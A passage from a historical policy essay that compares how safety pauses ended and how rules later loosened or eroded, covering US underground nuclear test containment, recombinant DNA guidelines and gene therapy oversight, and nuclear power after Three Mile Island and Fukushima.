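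Investigators first blamed undetected water, which the heat would have turned to steam. Later analysis discredited that idea and pointed to three features of the site. Wet clay probably kept the shell from forming properly, a buried cliff of hard rock reflected the shock back and strengthened it, and a nearby fault gave the gas a way up. The Office of Technology Assessment still called the exact cause a mystery in 1989. The government therefore restarted testing without settling the root cause, just as the airline had resumed Comet flights in March 1954.

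### The panel and the burial rules

The halt lasted six or seven months, depending on the account, and tests had resumed by 29 June 1971. Wendell Weart, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratory, chaired the panel that investigated the failure (Palevsky, 2006, *Interview with Wendell D. Weart*). The Atomic Energy Commission replaced its review group with a Containment Evaluation Panel, which had more experts on geology and groundwater and first met in March 1971.

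The panel reviewed the plan for every test, and each member gave a separate written judgement and a grade. By the 1980s an A meant high confidence that the explosion would stay contained, a B meant adequate confidence and a C meant some doubt. Under the guidelines, members had to ignore the test's cost, schedule and purpose. The containment standard was also stricter than the treaty's, which limited radioactivity beyond the national border. Under the panel's standard, instruments should detect no radioactivity outside the test site and no unexpected release inside it.

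The new safeguards dealt more with geology than with depth. By 1989 the usual depth was 400 feet times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, with a minimum of 600 feet, and planners had to base the calculation on the largest yield the device could physically produce. They chose the minimum after a study found that bombs at 600 feet or more were about half as likely to leak as bombs at less than 500, even when both were equally deep for their size. The formula gives about 860 feet for a ten-kiloton bomb like Baneberry, which was at 912, so a rule about depth alone would probably not have prevented the accident. The more relevant change was that the US Geological Survey examined each site for faults, clay, water and hard rock below, and testers avoided ground with a lot of wet clay. They found about one drill hole in 25 unsuitable for its intended test.

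On paper the panel could only advise the manager of the Nevada site, and it wasn't very independent. Weapons laboratories and the Defense Nuclear Agency held four of its six institutional seats, and its chairman from 1971, James Carothers, came from Livermore. Yet up to 1989 no manager had asked for permission to fire a test that even one member had graded C. That could mean the laboratories fixed doubtful plans early, or that members were reluctant to give a C. The interviews in *Caging the Dragon* support the first reading. A test director named Scolman says the old group was never a problem, but that after Baneberry "one worried mightily" about the new one.

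Before a test called Galena, instruments suggested a possible gap of about 30 feet in the material filling the hole. The test director, Jim Page, was sure there was no gap but couldn't prove it. The panel assumed the gap was real and approved the test only after judging that the explosion would stay contained anyway. The committee that returned the Comet to service made no comparable assumption about the cabin.

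### Releases before and after

The Office of Technology Assessment compiled every known release from American underground tests, including tests the government had never announced.

| Source of release | Curies |
|---|---|
| Des Moines, 1962 | 11,000,000 |
| Baneberry, 1970 | 6,700,000 |
| 28 other leaking tests, 1958–1970 | 7,600,000 |
| All tests after Baneberry, to 1988 | 54,000 |

Baneberry released about 124 times as much radioactivity as all the later tests together, which released 54,000 curies. Most of that smaller amount was released deliberately. After a 1986 test called Mighty Oak wrecked its tunnel equipment, staff let out 36,000 curies over several weeks, in favourable weather, so that they could get back in. Accidental leaks came to only about 11,500 curies. The comparison is slightly rough because the analysts adjusted accidental leaks to their level 12 hours after the explosion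 but did not adjust other releases.

Four of the more than 200 tests between the restart and 1988 counted as containment failures, and two of them happened in the first months, in 1971. One was the test of 29 June, which had received six top grades. Before the other, on 24 November, the panel expected gas to seep out but not to be detected off the site. Officials approved the test because they judged its purpose worth the risk. Monitors detected the gas off the site, and the testers never used that part of the site again.

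More than 200 tests without another Baneberry is good but not overwhelming evidence, since by the 3/*n* rule the true chance of such an accident could still have been as high as 1.5 percent per test. The tests also had hazards other than radioactivity. In 1984 the ground collapsed three hours after a tunnel test, injuring workers, one of whom later died. The panel had given that test nine A grades, and it counted as a success because no radioactivity escaped.

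### Why containment improved during an arms race

The treaty explains part of the improvement. Three of the four largest American leaks happened in 1962, before the treaty, and afterwards most leaks stayed within the Nevada site. But the treaty had been in force seven years when Baneberry vented, and the Soviet Union had signed it too. In December 1971 a US official counted six Soviet leaks over the previous year, and two large Soviet tests in late 1973 leaked heavily again. The National Security Archive finds that Moscow devoted no major resources to the problem. Both governments kept their complaints private, under what an American diplomat called a "gentlemen's agreement", so neither used publicity to enforce the treaty.

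Geology may account for some of the difference between the two countries, since Nevada's porous rock and deep water table make containment easier. But it can't explain why American containment improved after 1970, because the tests stayed at the same site.

A better explanation is that a leak could do much more harm to the American programme than to the Soviet one. The Baneberry leak made the front pages and stopped American testing for half a year, while Soviet testing continued. Soviet leaders faced no comparable public pressure. American diplomats urged them to contain their tests better, partly out of fear that leaks would strengthen opposition to all nuclear testing. This explanation fits how the two countries behaved under the same treaty, but the evidence does not prove that officials tightened the rules mainly to avoid another halt.

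The precautions also did little to slow weapons development. Scolman thought containment added a great deal to the basic cost of every test, while Carothers had heard others call it a small part of the total. Either way, the United States still carried out more than a dozen tests a year in the late 1980s and got the data it wanted. De Havilland, by contrast, could not sell Comets while it was making them safe.

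The panel gave these incentives practical effect because it could hold up a test before anything went wrong, but it did not remove the pressure to economise. Brownlee recalls that Los Alamos went so long without a leak that colleagues asked why the laboratory still needed five or six containment specialists when one might do. He found this argument very hard to rebut, and thought accidents elsewhere helped his side more than logic did. His engineers kept using the same plugs and filling for years because those had always worked, and turned down his group's proposals to improve them.

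## Recombinant DNA: strict rules in 1976 and their loosening

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from two sources, often two different species, and joining the pieces. A bacterium that takes up the joined molecule copies it each time it divides, so researchers can produce large amounts of a single gene and sometimes of the protein it encodes, such as insulin.

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA. Unlike the halts of the Comet, the Salk vaccine and American underground nuclear tests, this one came before any known accident. Work resumed in 1975. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued strict guidelines in 1976 and had dropped most of them by about 1982. The scientists involved describe the loosening as a response to evidence, while the historian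 Susan Wright attributes much of it to commercial and political interests.

### A halt before any accident

The worry began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 is a monkey virus that had contaminated some polio vaccine, and it causes tumours in hamsters. Mertz described her plan at a summer course, and Robert Pollack, one of the teachers, telephoned Berg to object. Berg postponed the experiment that autumn, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during most of the controversy.

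Berg's group lost out because of its caution. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Mertz found an easy way to join DNA in 1972, made molecules that could in theory have copied themselves in *E. coli*, and destroyed them in a steriliser. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco then used her method on plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA that raised fewer fears about cancer. They cloned bacterial genes in the spring of 1973. By October they had cloned frog DNA with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, who had not told Berg about the experiment. Stanford and the University of California later held the patent on the method, with Cohen and Boyer as its legal inventors.

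Boyer described the first results at a conference in June 1973, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, whose committee published its recommendations in July 1974. The committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. It advised scientists only to "carefully weigh" experiments with animal DNA. It also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called an international meeting for early 1975.

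The condition for restarting was loose. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The annual report of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which committee member James Watson directed, describes the halt as lasting until the meeting could discuss whether the experiments posed any plausible danger to the public (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1976). In practice, then, restarting depended on agreement among scientists rather than on a particular test result.

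*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. Berg and the NIH biochemist Maxine Singer had helped organise it, so they aren't neutral witnesses, but their account is plausible because the halt covered few experiments, had a foreseeable end, and was called for by people who were giving up their own work. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of copies of a 16-page letter promising to stop experiments he had already begun. The halt did not cover patents, and Stanford applied for one on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the call for restraint.

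### Asilomar

About 150 scientists, including some 60 from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the participants. The biologist David Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of military uses and of the genetic engineering of people. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had more say, but the conference never formally discussed it.

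The participants could not measure the hazard because they had deferred the experiments that might have measured it. They had to rely on judgement, and they disagreed. A panel on plasmids proposed an elaborate ranking of experiments by risk. Watson called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions, and Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months. A panel on animal viruses thought that existing precautions for cancer viruses were enough for most experiments. One member, Andrew Lewis of the NIH, disagreed and wanted to wait for bacteria and carriers that could not survive outside the laboratory. A day later his colleagues endorsed that kind of protection too.

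The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner did the most to promote this idea, called biological containment. On the evening before the final vote, lawyers explained how a court might hold scientists liable for an infection. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened the scientists' resolve to settle the matter themselves.

On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly for Brenner's statement that "work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over". Four or five people opposed the full provisional agreement, including Watson and Cohen, who protested that he couldn't support a text he hadn't seen. The next day a new NIH advisory committee held its first meeting and adopted the agreement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

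*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises the two principles behind the agreement. Scientists should plan containment into every experiment, and should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. A sealed laboratory and a weakened bacterium protect people against many hazards, including some nobody has thought of, whereas the Comet modifications of March 1954 dealt only with suspected faults.

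### The levels of containment

The NIH guidelines, published in July 1976, set four levels of physical containment. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice. P2 added restricted access and protection against airborne droplets. P3 required a specially built laboratory in which air flowed inwards, and P4 required the kind of sealed facility used for the deadliest viruses.

The guidelines also graded the bacteria. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which came from a patient in the 1920s. An EK2 system had to be so weakened that no more than one in 100 million cells would preserve the cloned DNA or pass it on outside the laboratory. EK3 systems had to meet the same standard in tests on animals or people. Curtiss built the first EK2 strain, which needed nutrients that are scarce in nature and died when exposed to bile.

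In a common experiment of the period, called a shotgun experiment, researchers cut up all the DNA of a mouse and put the fragments into *E. coli* at random. This worried the authorities because a fragment might contain a dormant tumour virus. They lowered the required containment in steps.

| Guidelines in force | Laboratory | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | P3 | EK2 |
| Revision of December 1978 | P2 | EK2 |
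| Revision of January 1980 | P1 | EK1 |
| By 1982 | Exempt in most cases | Exempt in most cases |

The 1976 rules set containment for human DNA a level higher, at P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain, because it seemed more likely to carry viruses that could infect people. By 1980 researchers could handle most human DNA the same way as mouse DNA.

*Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how the NIH exempted more experiments and cut duplicate reviews. As it did so, local biosafety committees took over much of the remaining oversight. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, institutions that took NIH money had to set up these committees, which under NIH policy need at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. Oversight was therefore delegated, but the outside members provided a check that de Havilland's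 inspectors had lacked.

The guidelines were binding only on people who took federal money. A university scientist who broke them could lose a grant, but this penalty didn't apply to private companies, which had no such grants.

### The evidence for loosening

Some of the evidence was available before the 1976 rules. At Asilomar, two British bacteriologists presented experiments in which K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for the participants to take this in. In June 1977, specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether a laboratory accident could make K-12 cause an epidemic. The strain had lost features that bacteria need to settle in the intestine, and researchers who had deliberately added genes for known disease-causing traits had failed to make it dangerous. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach,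 wrote to Fredrickson that the participants agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

That finding covered only the risk of an epidemic. A bacterium that can't start an epidemic might still harm the person who swallows it, or pass a gene to a hardier strain. Participants were unanimous about epidemics but disagreed about these other risks, and newspapers and politicians mostly heard about the unanimous finding.

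Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH directly tested another of the feared hazards, that bacteria carrying the genes of a tumour virus could infect an animal. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so readily that even a tiny dose leaves detectable antibodies. Under maximum containment, their team put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and checked them for infection. For comparison, they gave other mice the virus itself or its DNA.

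Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some injected preparations of carriers with two copies joined end to end, which can release a complete viral genome, did cause infections, though far less efficiently than the virus itself. Supporters of looser rules concluded that putting a virus into *E. coli* made it much safer to handle. Critics replied that cloning had given the virus a new, though inefficient, way to reach an animal, and that one mouse virus could not represent every hazardous gene.

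The experiment is still better evidence than most regulators had in the cases described so far, because a bad result was possible and would have been hard to ignore. The team published in March 1979, after the NIH had announced its first large revision, so the timing fits the later loosening better than the earlier one. Members of the advisory committee probably knew the results sooner, since Rowe was one of them. His membership also connected the team to the policy debate.

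In 1977 biologists discovered that animal genes contain long interruptions, now called introns, which cells must edit out before they can make a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a random fragment of mouse DNA was unlikely to make a working mouse protein in *E. coli*, harmful or not. Yi lists this discovery among the NIH's reasons for loosening the rules in late 1978.

### Insulin, patents and Congress

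Researchers were by then racing to clone the insulin gene, since diabetics depended on insulin from cattle and pigs. Boyer and a venture capitalist, Robert Swanson, had founded Genentech in April 1976. Its rivals were Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, which was linked to the company Biogen, and Howard Goodman's laboratory in San Francisco. Cloning human insulin DNA required a P4 laboratory, and very few existed. Gilbert's group eventually worked in one in Britain, after a public fight over safety in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

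Goodman's laboratory broke the rules in 1977. Axel Ullrich, a researcher there, used a plasmid called pBR322 to clone rat insulin DNA from mid-January to early March. The NIH committee had approved the plasmid but not yet certified it, and Ullrich thought approval was enough. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones for another month before destroying them. It then repeated the work with a different, certified plasmid and published that result. Some people doubted this account because the team had finished the new work only three weeks after certification. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

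Genentech legally avoided the guidelines' strictest containment levels by using an artificial gene. Its collaborators built the gene from chemicals, so the bacteria never received unknown pieces of animal DNA, which were the hazard those levels were meant to contain. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists, later said that the controversy had influenced the switch to a synthetic gene. The company announced a bacterium that made the human hormone somatostatin in December 1977 and one that made human insulin in September 1978, after which the drug maker Eli Lilly signed a contract with it. The synthetic gene also gave Genentech a way to profit while its competitors waited for secure laboratories.

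Meanwhile, Congress considered making the rules legally binding on everyone, including companies. One House subcommittee held hearings on twelve days between March and September 1977 and published them as *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). A Senate bill by Edward Kennedy would have created a separate national commission to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied hard against such bills. Cohen played a large part in the opposition while Stanford was seeking a patent on his work, and he also advised Cetus, a biotechnology company.

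University patent offices also took an interest in the bills. In August 1977 an administrator at the University of Minnesota wrote to a government lawyer who handled health patents that it was hard to know which bill deserved "our efforts", and favoured leaving supervision with the health department (Fornell (1977), in *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*). Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that September, and none of the bills became law.

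The influence of foreign competition was harder to determine, because other countries had rules too. In 1976 European governments could choose between American and British guidelines, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European response. American scientists could still argue that rivals in any country with looser rules might get ahead, and officials in those countries could say the same about the United States.

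Companies did not always want fewer rules. MIT historian Scheffler (2025) finds that the local controversies around Boston helped the commercial biotechnology industry operate there and did not hinder research. A firm deciding where to build a laboratory may prefer a town with strict, settled rules to one where residents could still force it to stop.

### Learning from evidence, or yielding to interests

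Berg and Singer present the episode as a model for regulating under uncertainty. Officials adopted strict guidelines that they could relax as they learned more, and they later relaxed them. Governments more often act only after people have been hurt, or keep strict rules after learning that the risk is small. By 1995 scientists had done "literally millions" of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and most needed no official oversight. If a million experiments have passed safely, the 3/*n* rule puts the accident rate below about three per million, counting only accidents whose harm somebody would have noticed and traced to a laboratory.

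The timing also suggests that commercial pressure was not enough to loosen the rules. Fredrickson points out that nobody substantively relaxed the Asilomar agreement until the end of 1978, nearly four years after the meeting. If commercial pressure had been enough, the rules would probably have been relaxed in 1977, when the insulin race was under way and work with the human gene still required a P4 laboratory. Instead, Genentech changed its method. The NIH changed the rules only after the Falmouth meeting and the discovery of introns, and it did so in dated public documents that gave its reasons.

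Some scientists thought even this loosening was too slow. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1978) reported that there was not even a hint that unrestrained research would cause the feared harm. It argued that the ability to cause disease is hard to create by chance, and that viruses had probably been moving DNA between species throughout evolution.

Wright, by contrast, argues in *Molecular Politics*, a comparison of American and British policy from 1972 to 1982, that considerable scientific uncertainty persisted throughout. If so, the facts alone could not determine the right policy, and someone had to decide how to handle the uncertainty. She argues that elite biomedical researchers, and later industry, had the most influence over that decision. In her account, scientists at Asilomar treated the issue as a technical one, which made them the natural people to settle it, and committees then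 concentrated on the hazards that were easiest to dismiss.

The British comparison is her strongest evidence. Britain's advisory group included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and for a couple of years British policy differed from American policy. After 1978, concern about international competition overcame the unions' reservations, and the two countries' policies converged again. The unionists had access to the same Falmouth conclusions as everyone else, but those conclusions were not enough to make them give way.

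Wright also took part in the dispute. A photograph held by the National Library of Medicine shows her speaking at the NIH's public review of the draft guidelines in February 1976. Berg, Singer and Fredrickson had more at stake, since they were defending their own decisions.

The ethicist LeRoy Walters served three terms on the NIH committee and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He thinks the main problem from 1976 to 1978 was that the guidelines had no clear procedure for changing them, so any proposal to revise them could look like an attempt to break them. An activist health secretary and a Congress that seemed ready to create a new regulator may have slowed the revisions further. If so, the four-year wait was partly political, and it is weaker evidence of patience than Fredrickson's dates suggest. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the committee together delayed the research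 by two or three years at most.

The learning account explains the treatment of *E. coli* K-12 better. The strain's weakness was well established, the polyoma results were mostly reassuring, and the NIH kept special controls on the most worrying material, such as genes for potent toxins. The learning account also explains why the NIH broadened its advisory committee while loosening the rules. In late 1978, at the health secretary's urging, it added members with social and public-interest backgrounds, which a government merely giving in to industry would have had little reason to do.

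Wright's account better explains how far and how fast the NIH loosened the rules after 1979. The authorities soon also exempted common experiments in baker's yeast, although nobody had run the equivalent of the polyoma test on yeast. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers proposed abolishing the committee and making the remaining rules voluntary. By then companies were moving from laboratory flasks to industrial production, and the hazard experiments had provided little evidence about the risks to workers exposed to large volumes of bacteria. Fredrickson and the committee's new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, rejected the proposal. They loosened the rules further but kept the committee, partly to reassure the public.

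Both accounts can explain why several industrialised countries loosened their rules at about the same time, since their governments had the same evidence and feared the same competitors. The evidence alone would probably have justified treating K-12 experiments as routine, so that part of the loosening counts as a relaxation in the strict sense. There was less published evidence for the wider exemptions when officials granted them, although no harm followed.

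### From bacteria to patients

By about 1982 the committee had nearly finished the job that Asilomar had given it, and it soon took on another. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, had used recombinant DNA without authorisation to try to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, for thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. An NIH inquiry found that he had broken both the DNA guidelines and the rules protecting human subjects. Fredrickson imposed penalties on his current grants and restricted his chances of new ones for three years.

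In November 1982 a presidential commission on bioethics published *Splicing Life*, which suggested that the committee might review attempts to put genes into patients. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes the plan that followed in January 1984, under which a subcommittee and then the full committee would review each proposed trial. Walters led the group that wrote the questions researchers had to answer. In 1990 doctors at the NIH carried out the first authorised gene transfer.

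These reviews took place in public, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also had to approve each trial, reviewed them in private. The FDA developed its own expertise in gene therapy in the early 1990s, and researchers complained that two federal bodies were checking the same plans. In 1996 the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, tried to abolish the committee. After objections from scientists and others, including the American Society for Microbiology, he kept it as a forum for discussing novel trials, but it could no longer approve or reject them.

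The committee had reviewed a University of Pennsylvania trial of a treatment for deficiency of the liver enzyme OTC, without which ammonia builds up in the blood. The researchers planned to deliver a working gene inside a modified cold virus. Committee members worried about sending the virus straight into the liver, and the researchers agreed to inject it into the general bloodstream instead. The FDA later had them switch back to the liver. Nobody told the committee, which was then being reorganised.

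Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of the disease, received the virus in September 1999. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later. Nobody can be sure that the other route would have saved him. But the FDA found that earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the team should have stopped the trial and reported them. Gelsinger's ammonia level was also too high for him to take part under the trial's rules, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a related virus.

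The problem went well beyond Pennsylvania. Researchers testing similar viruses had to report serious harm to the NIH immediately. When officials checked after Gelsinger's death, they learned of 691 such events, of which researchers had reported only 39 on time. This was erosion, because the reporting rule stayed the same on paper while most of the people bound by it ignored it, and no evidence had shown that the reports were unnecessary. Financial interests may have contributed, since the university and the trial's leader both held shares in a company with rights to the research. Fredrickson wrote in his memoir that he expected new rules, especially on researchers' financial interests.

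The NIH tightened its rules for a time. From 2000, researchers could not enrol patients until the committee had finished its initial review, and the NIH pressed them to report harm. The committee's role then shrank again, this time by open decisions. In 2013 an Institute of Medicine panel advised the NIH to send it only exceptional trials, and the NIH began doing so in 2016. In 2018 the heads of the NIH and the FDA argued that gene therapy's risks no longer looked unique and that the FDA's review already covered them.

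In April 2019 the NIH stopped having the committee review individual trials, renamed it, and gave it the broader task of advising on emerging biotechnologies. This change was much easier to justify than the missing reports of the 1990s, because doctors had by then treated many patients and the FDA had approved the first gene therapies. Local biosafety committees and the FDA still reviewed each trial, but a national committee no longer examined the plans in public before the first patient received a dose.

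## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, the US government stopped licensing new reactors to operate. It started again 17 months later under stricter rules, and the country's utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, replaced its regulator and wrote new standards. By 2026 it had restarted 15 of its 54 reactors. Most of the new safeguards lasted in both countries, but a plant owner in each country misled the regulator about a serious hazard.

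### A pause for new plants only

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve on the second reactor at Three Mile Island stuck open, and cooling water escaped. The emergency cooling started correctly, but the control panel did not make the leak clear, and the operators cut the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted, but the containment building held. According to a history of the period by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor. About 144,000 people left the area over five days.

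The root cause of the Three Mile Island accident was harder to fix than the stuck valve. Regulators had planned for a break in a large pipe and paid little attention to small faults that operators could make worse. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants. In 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but nobody made sure that other plants learned from it.

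The NRC stopped granting operating licences after the accident, while most reactors that already had one kept running. In February 1980 it again allowed new plants to load fuel and run tests at low power. In August it issued the first full-power licence, to North Anna 2 in Virginia, and more than 40 other reactors got theirs over the next nine years. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which was shut down for refuelling when the accident happened, was not allowed to restart until 1985.

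Owners had to train and test operators more rigorously, make more use of simulators and reassess their control rooms. The NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every site and opened an office to study operating data from all plants, a direct response to the missed warning from Davis-Besse. In November 1980 it sent owners and applicants *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements*, its consolidated list of approved changes. North Anna 2 got its licence before the NRC had finished the list, much as two vaccine makers had resumed sales in May 1955 before officials revised the polio rules.

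The emergency-planning rule caused the most trouble. After the confused evacuation of 1979, the NRC required every utility to plan with state and local officials for evacuating everyone within ten miles. New York refused to take part at Shoreham, on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed never to operate the finished plant. Massachusetts refused at Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire, because it thought nobody could clear the crowded beaches nearby. In 1988 the NRC decided that it could accept a plan from the utility alone, assuming that officials would do their best in a real emergency, and it later licensed Seabrook. The NRC made this change openly, and without it one state could have vetoed a plant in another, but the agency had no new evidence that people could get off the beaches.

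All applicants faced the same pause and requirements. Utilities also had local monopolies at the time, so none could take a neighbour's customers while the neighbour waited. Delays still cost them heavy interest on unfinished plants, and no utility had ordered a new reactor since 1978.

### Grades from other utilities

In October 1979 a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. Within two months the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years INPO sends a team, including engineers on loan from other utilities, to each plant for a couple of weeks. The team watches people run and maintain the reactor, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Around 2011 INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

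The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will talk freely. But once a year it gathers the utilities' chief executives and shows them each other's grades. An executive whose plant did badly faces peers who know that an accident there would hurt them too. The utilities' mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums.

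*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) gives the standard explanation of why executives accept this. After a serious accident, the public and Congress would not distinguish between well-run and badly run plants, so the worst operator in the country could put all the others out of business. Careful owners therefore had a reason to make careless ones improve. American law has strengthened this reason since 1975 by requiring the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

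Public reactions to Chernobyl support Rees. The Soviet reactor that exploded in April 1986 had an entirely different design from American ones, yet in a poll the following month 78 percent of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States. Nuclear companies therefore had an incentive to prevent accidents at each other's plants, whereas in the Comet case Boeing gained time on a competitor whose aircraft had crashed.

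Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board blaming the company's management, and its top executives left in 1988. Rees concludes that INPO's private criticism worked because it was backed by the NRC's power to close a plant. Owners have much less reason to listen to their peers if the regulator is unlikely to act.

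### Fewer shutdowns, and a hole at Davis-Besse

Reactors shut themselves down automatically when instruments detect certain problems. By INPO's figures, a typical American reactor did this about seven times a year around 1980, fewer than twice around 1990, and not at all in a typical year by 2010. It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO produced, because the NRC was tightening its rules over the same years and staff were gaining experience with their reactors. Owners also lose revenue when a reactor shuts down, so they would have wanted fewer shutdowns even without any concern for safety.

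American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown, but that is too little operating time to rule out a substantial risk. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate could be as high as one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, or one every 16 years on average for a fleet of about 94 reactors.

By the early 1990s the industry was objecting to the rules. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin, in a report for an industry group, called the NRC's policies a "serious threat to America's nuclear energy resource". The NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, accepted that the agency might be imposing some costs that safety did not justify. In 1995 the commission endorsed wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood of each chain of failures and so can identify requirements that add little to safety. This was a reasonable basis for relaxing the rules,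 although in the 1980s such estimates of the chance of a meltdown could be ten times too high or too low. The commissioners still trusted layers of backup equipment more, and in 1997 they required a spray system in a new reactor design even though the calculations indicated that it was safe enough without one.

Critics thought the NRC was already too lenient. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) used NRC data to show that some "high priority" safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. For at least those issues, the response to Three Mile Island was weaker in practice than on paper.

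The worst failure was at Davis-Besse, where workers found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel in March 2002. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick had been holding back the reactor's cooling water, at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

The corrosion had gone on for years. Rust particles had been clogging air filters, and a photograph taken in 2000 showed reddish deposits on the lid. The owner, FirstEnergy, never fully cleaned and inspected the lid. In August 2001 the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to check their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next planned shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the wish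 to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision. In 2006 the company paid $28 million to resolve a criminal case over its employees' false statements to the NRC about earlier inspections.

Neither INPO's visiting teams nor the resident inspectors had caught the problem. The plant's official performance indicators were all green, the best rating, partly because they tracked events such as unplanned shutdowns, which a slowly corroding lid does not cause until it fails. Safeguards had eroded through gradual drift, as people got used to a warning sign because nothing bad had followed it so far. The NRC kept the plant closed for two years and required inspections of reactor lids. INPO responded with *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004).

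### A weaker copy in offshore drilling

American officials hoped the oil industry would copy INPO after BP's Macondo well blew out in April 2010, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig. The government stopped deepwater drilling in May and lifted the moratorium in October, on condition that companies met new rules on well design and showed they could contain a blowout. The national commission on the spill concluded in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report, that the industry would not reduce the risks enough without effective government oversight. It also proposed a safety institute modelled on INPO. In 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its main lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute (API). The commission had found that lobbying compromised API's work on standards, as Petroleum News reported, and that API had resisted safety-management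 rules for years, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. The oil industry also lacked other conditions that made INPO work. Oil companies compete with each other and guard their methods, and one well can involve several of them, as at Macondo, where BP, Transocean and Halliburton all made mistakes. The offshore regulator had too few experts to enforce its own rules, as a National Academies report noted, so companies had less to fear from it than utilities had from the NRC. In 2016 a new regulator tightened the rules for blowout preventers, the heavy valves meant to seal a runaway well. The Trump administration loosened parts of this rule in 2019 to reduce costs, and the Biden administration tightened some of them again in 2023. These reversals suggest that the party in power mattered more than new evidence about wells.

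### Japan closes its reactors

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down for lack of cooling, and about 160,000 people fled. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but put off building defences against it. The safety regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 a parliamentary inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

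Japan's reactors shut down in stages, without a single order closing the whole fleet. In May 2011 the prime minister asked the utility Chubu Electric to shut its Hamaoka plant because seismologists expected a very large earthquake there. Elsewhere, operators stopped their reactors one by one for routine inspections, and national and local politicians would not let them restart. Reactors had supplied about 30 percent of the country's electricity before the disaster, and 14 months after it they supplied none. Two reactors at Ohi then ran from July 2012 to September 2013 under temporary criteria.

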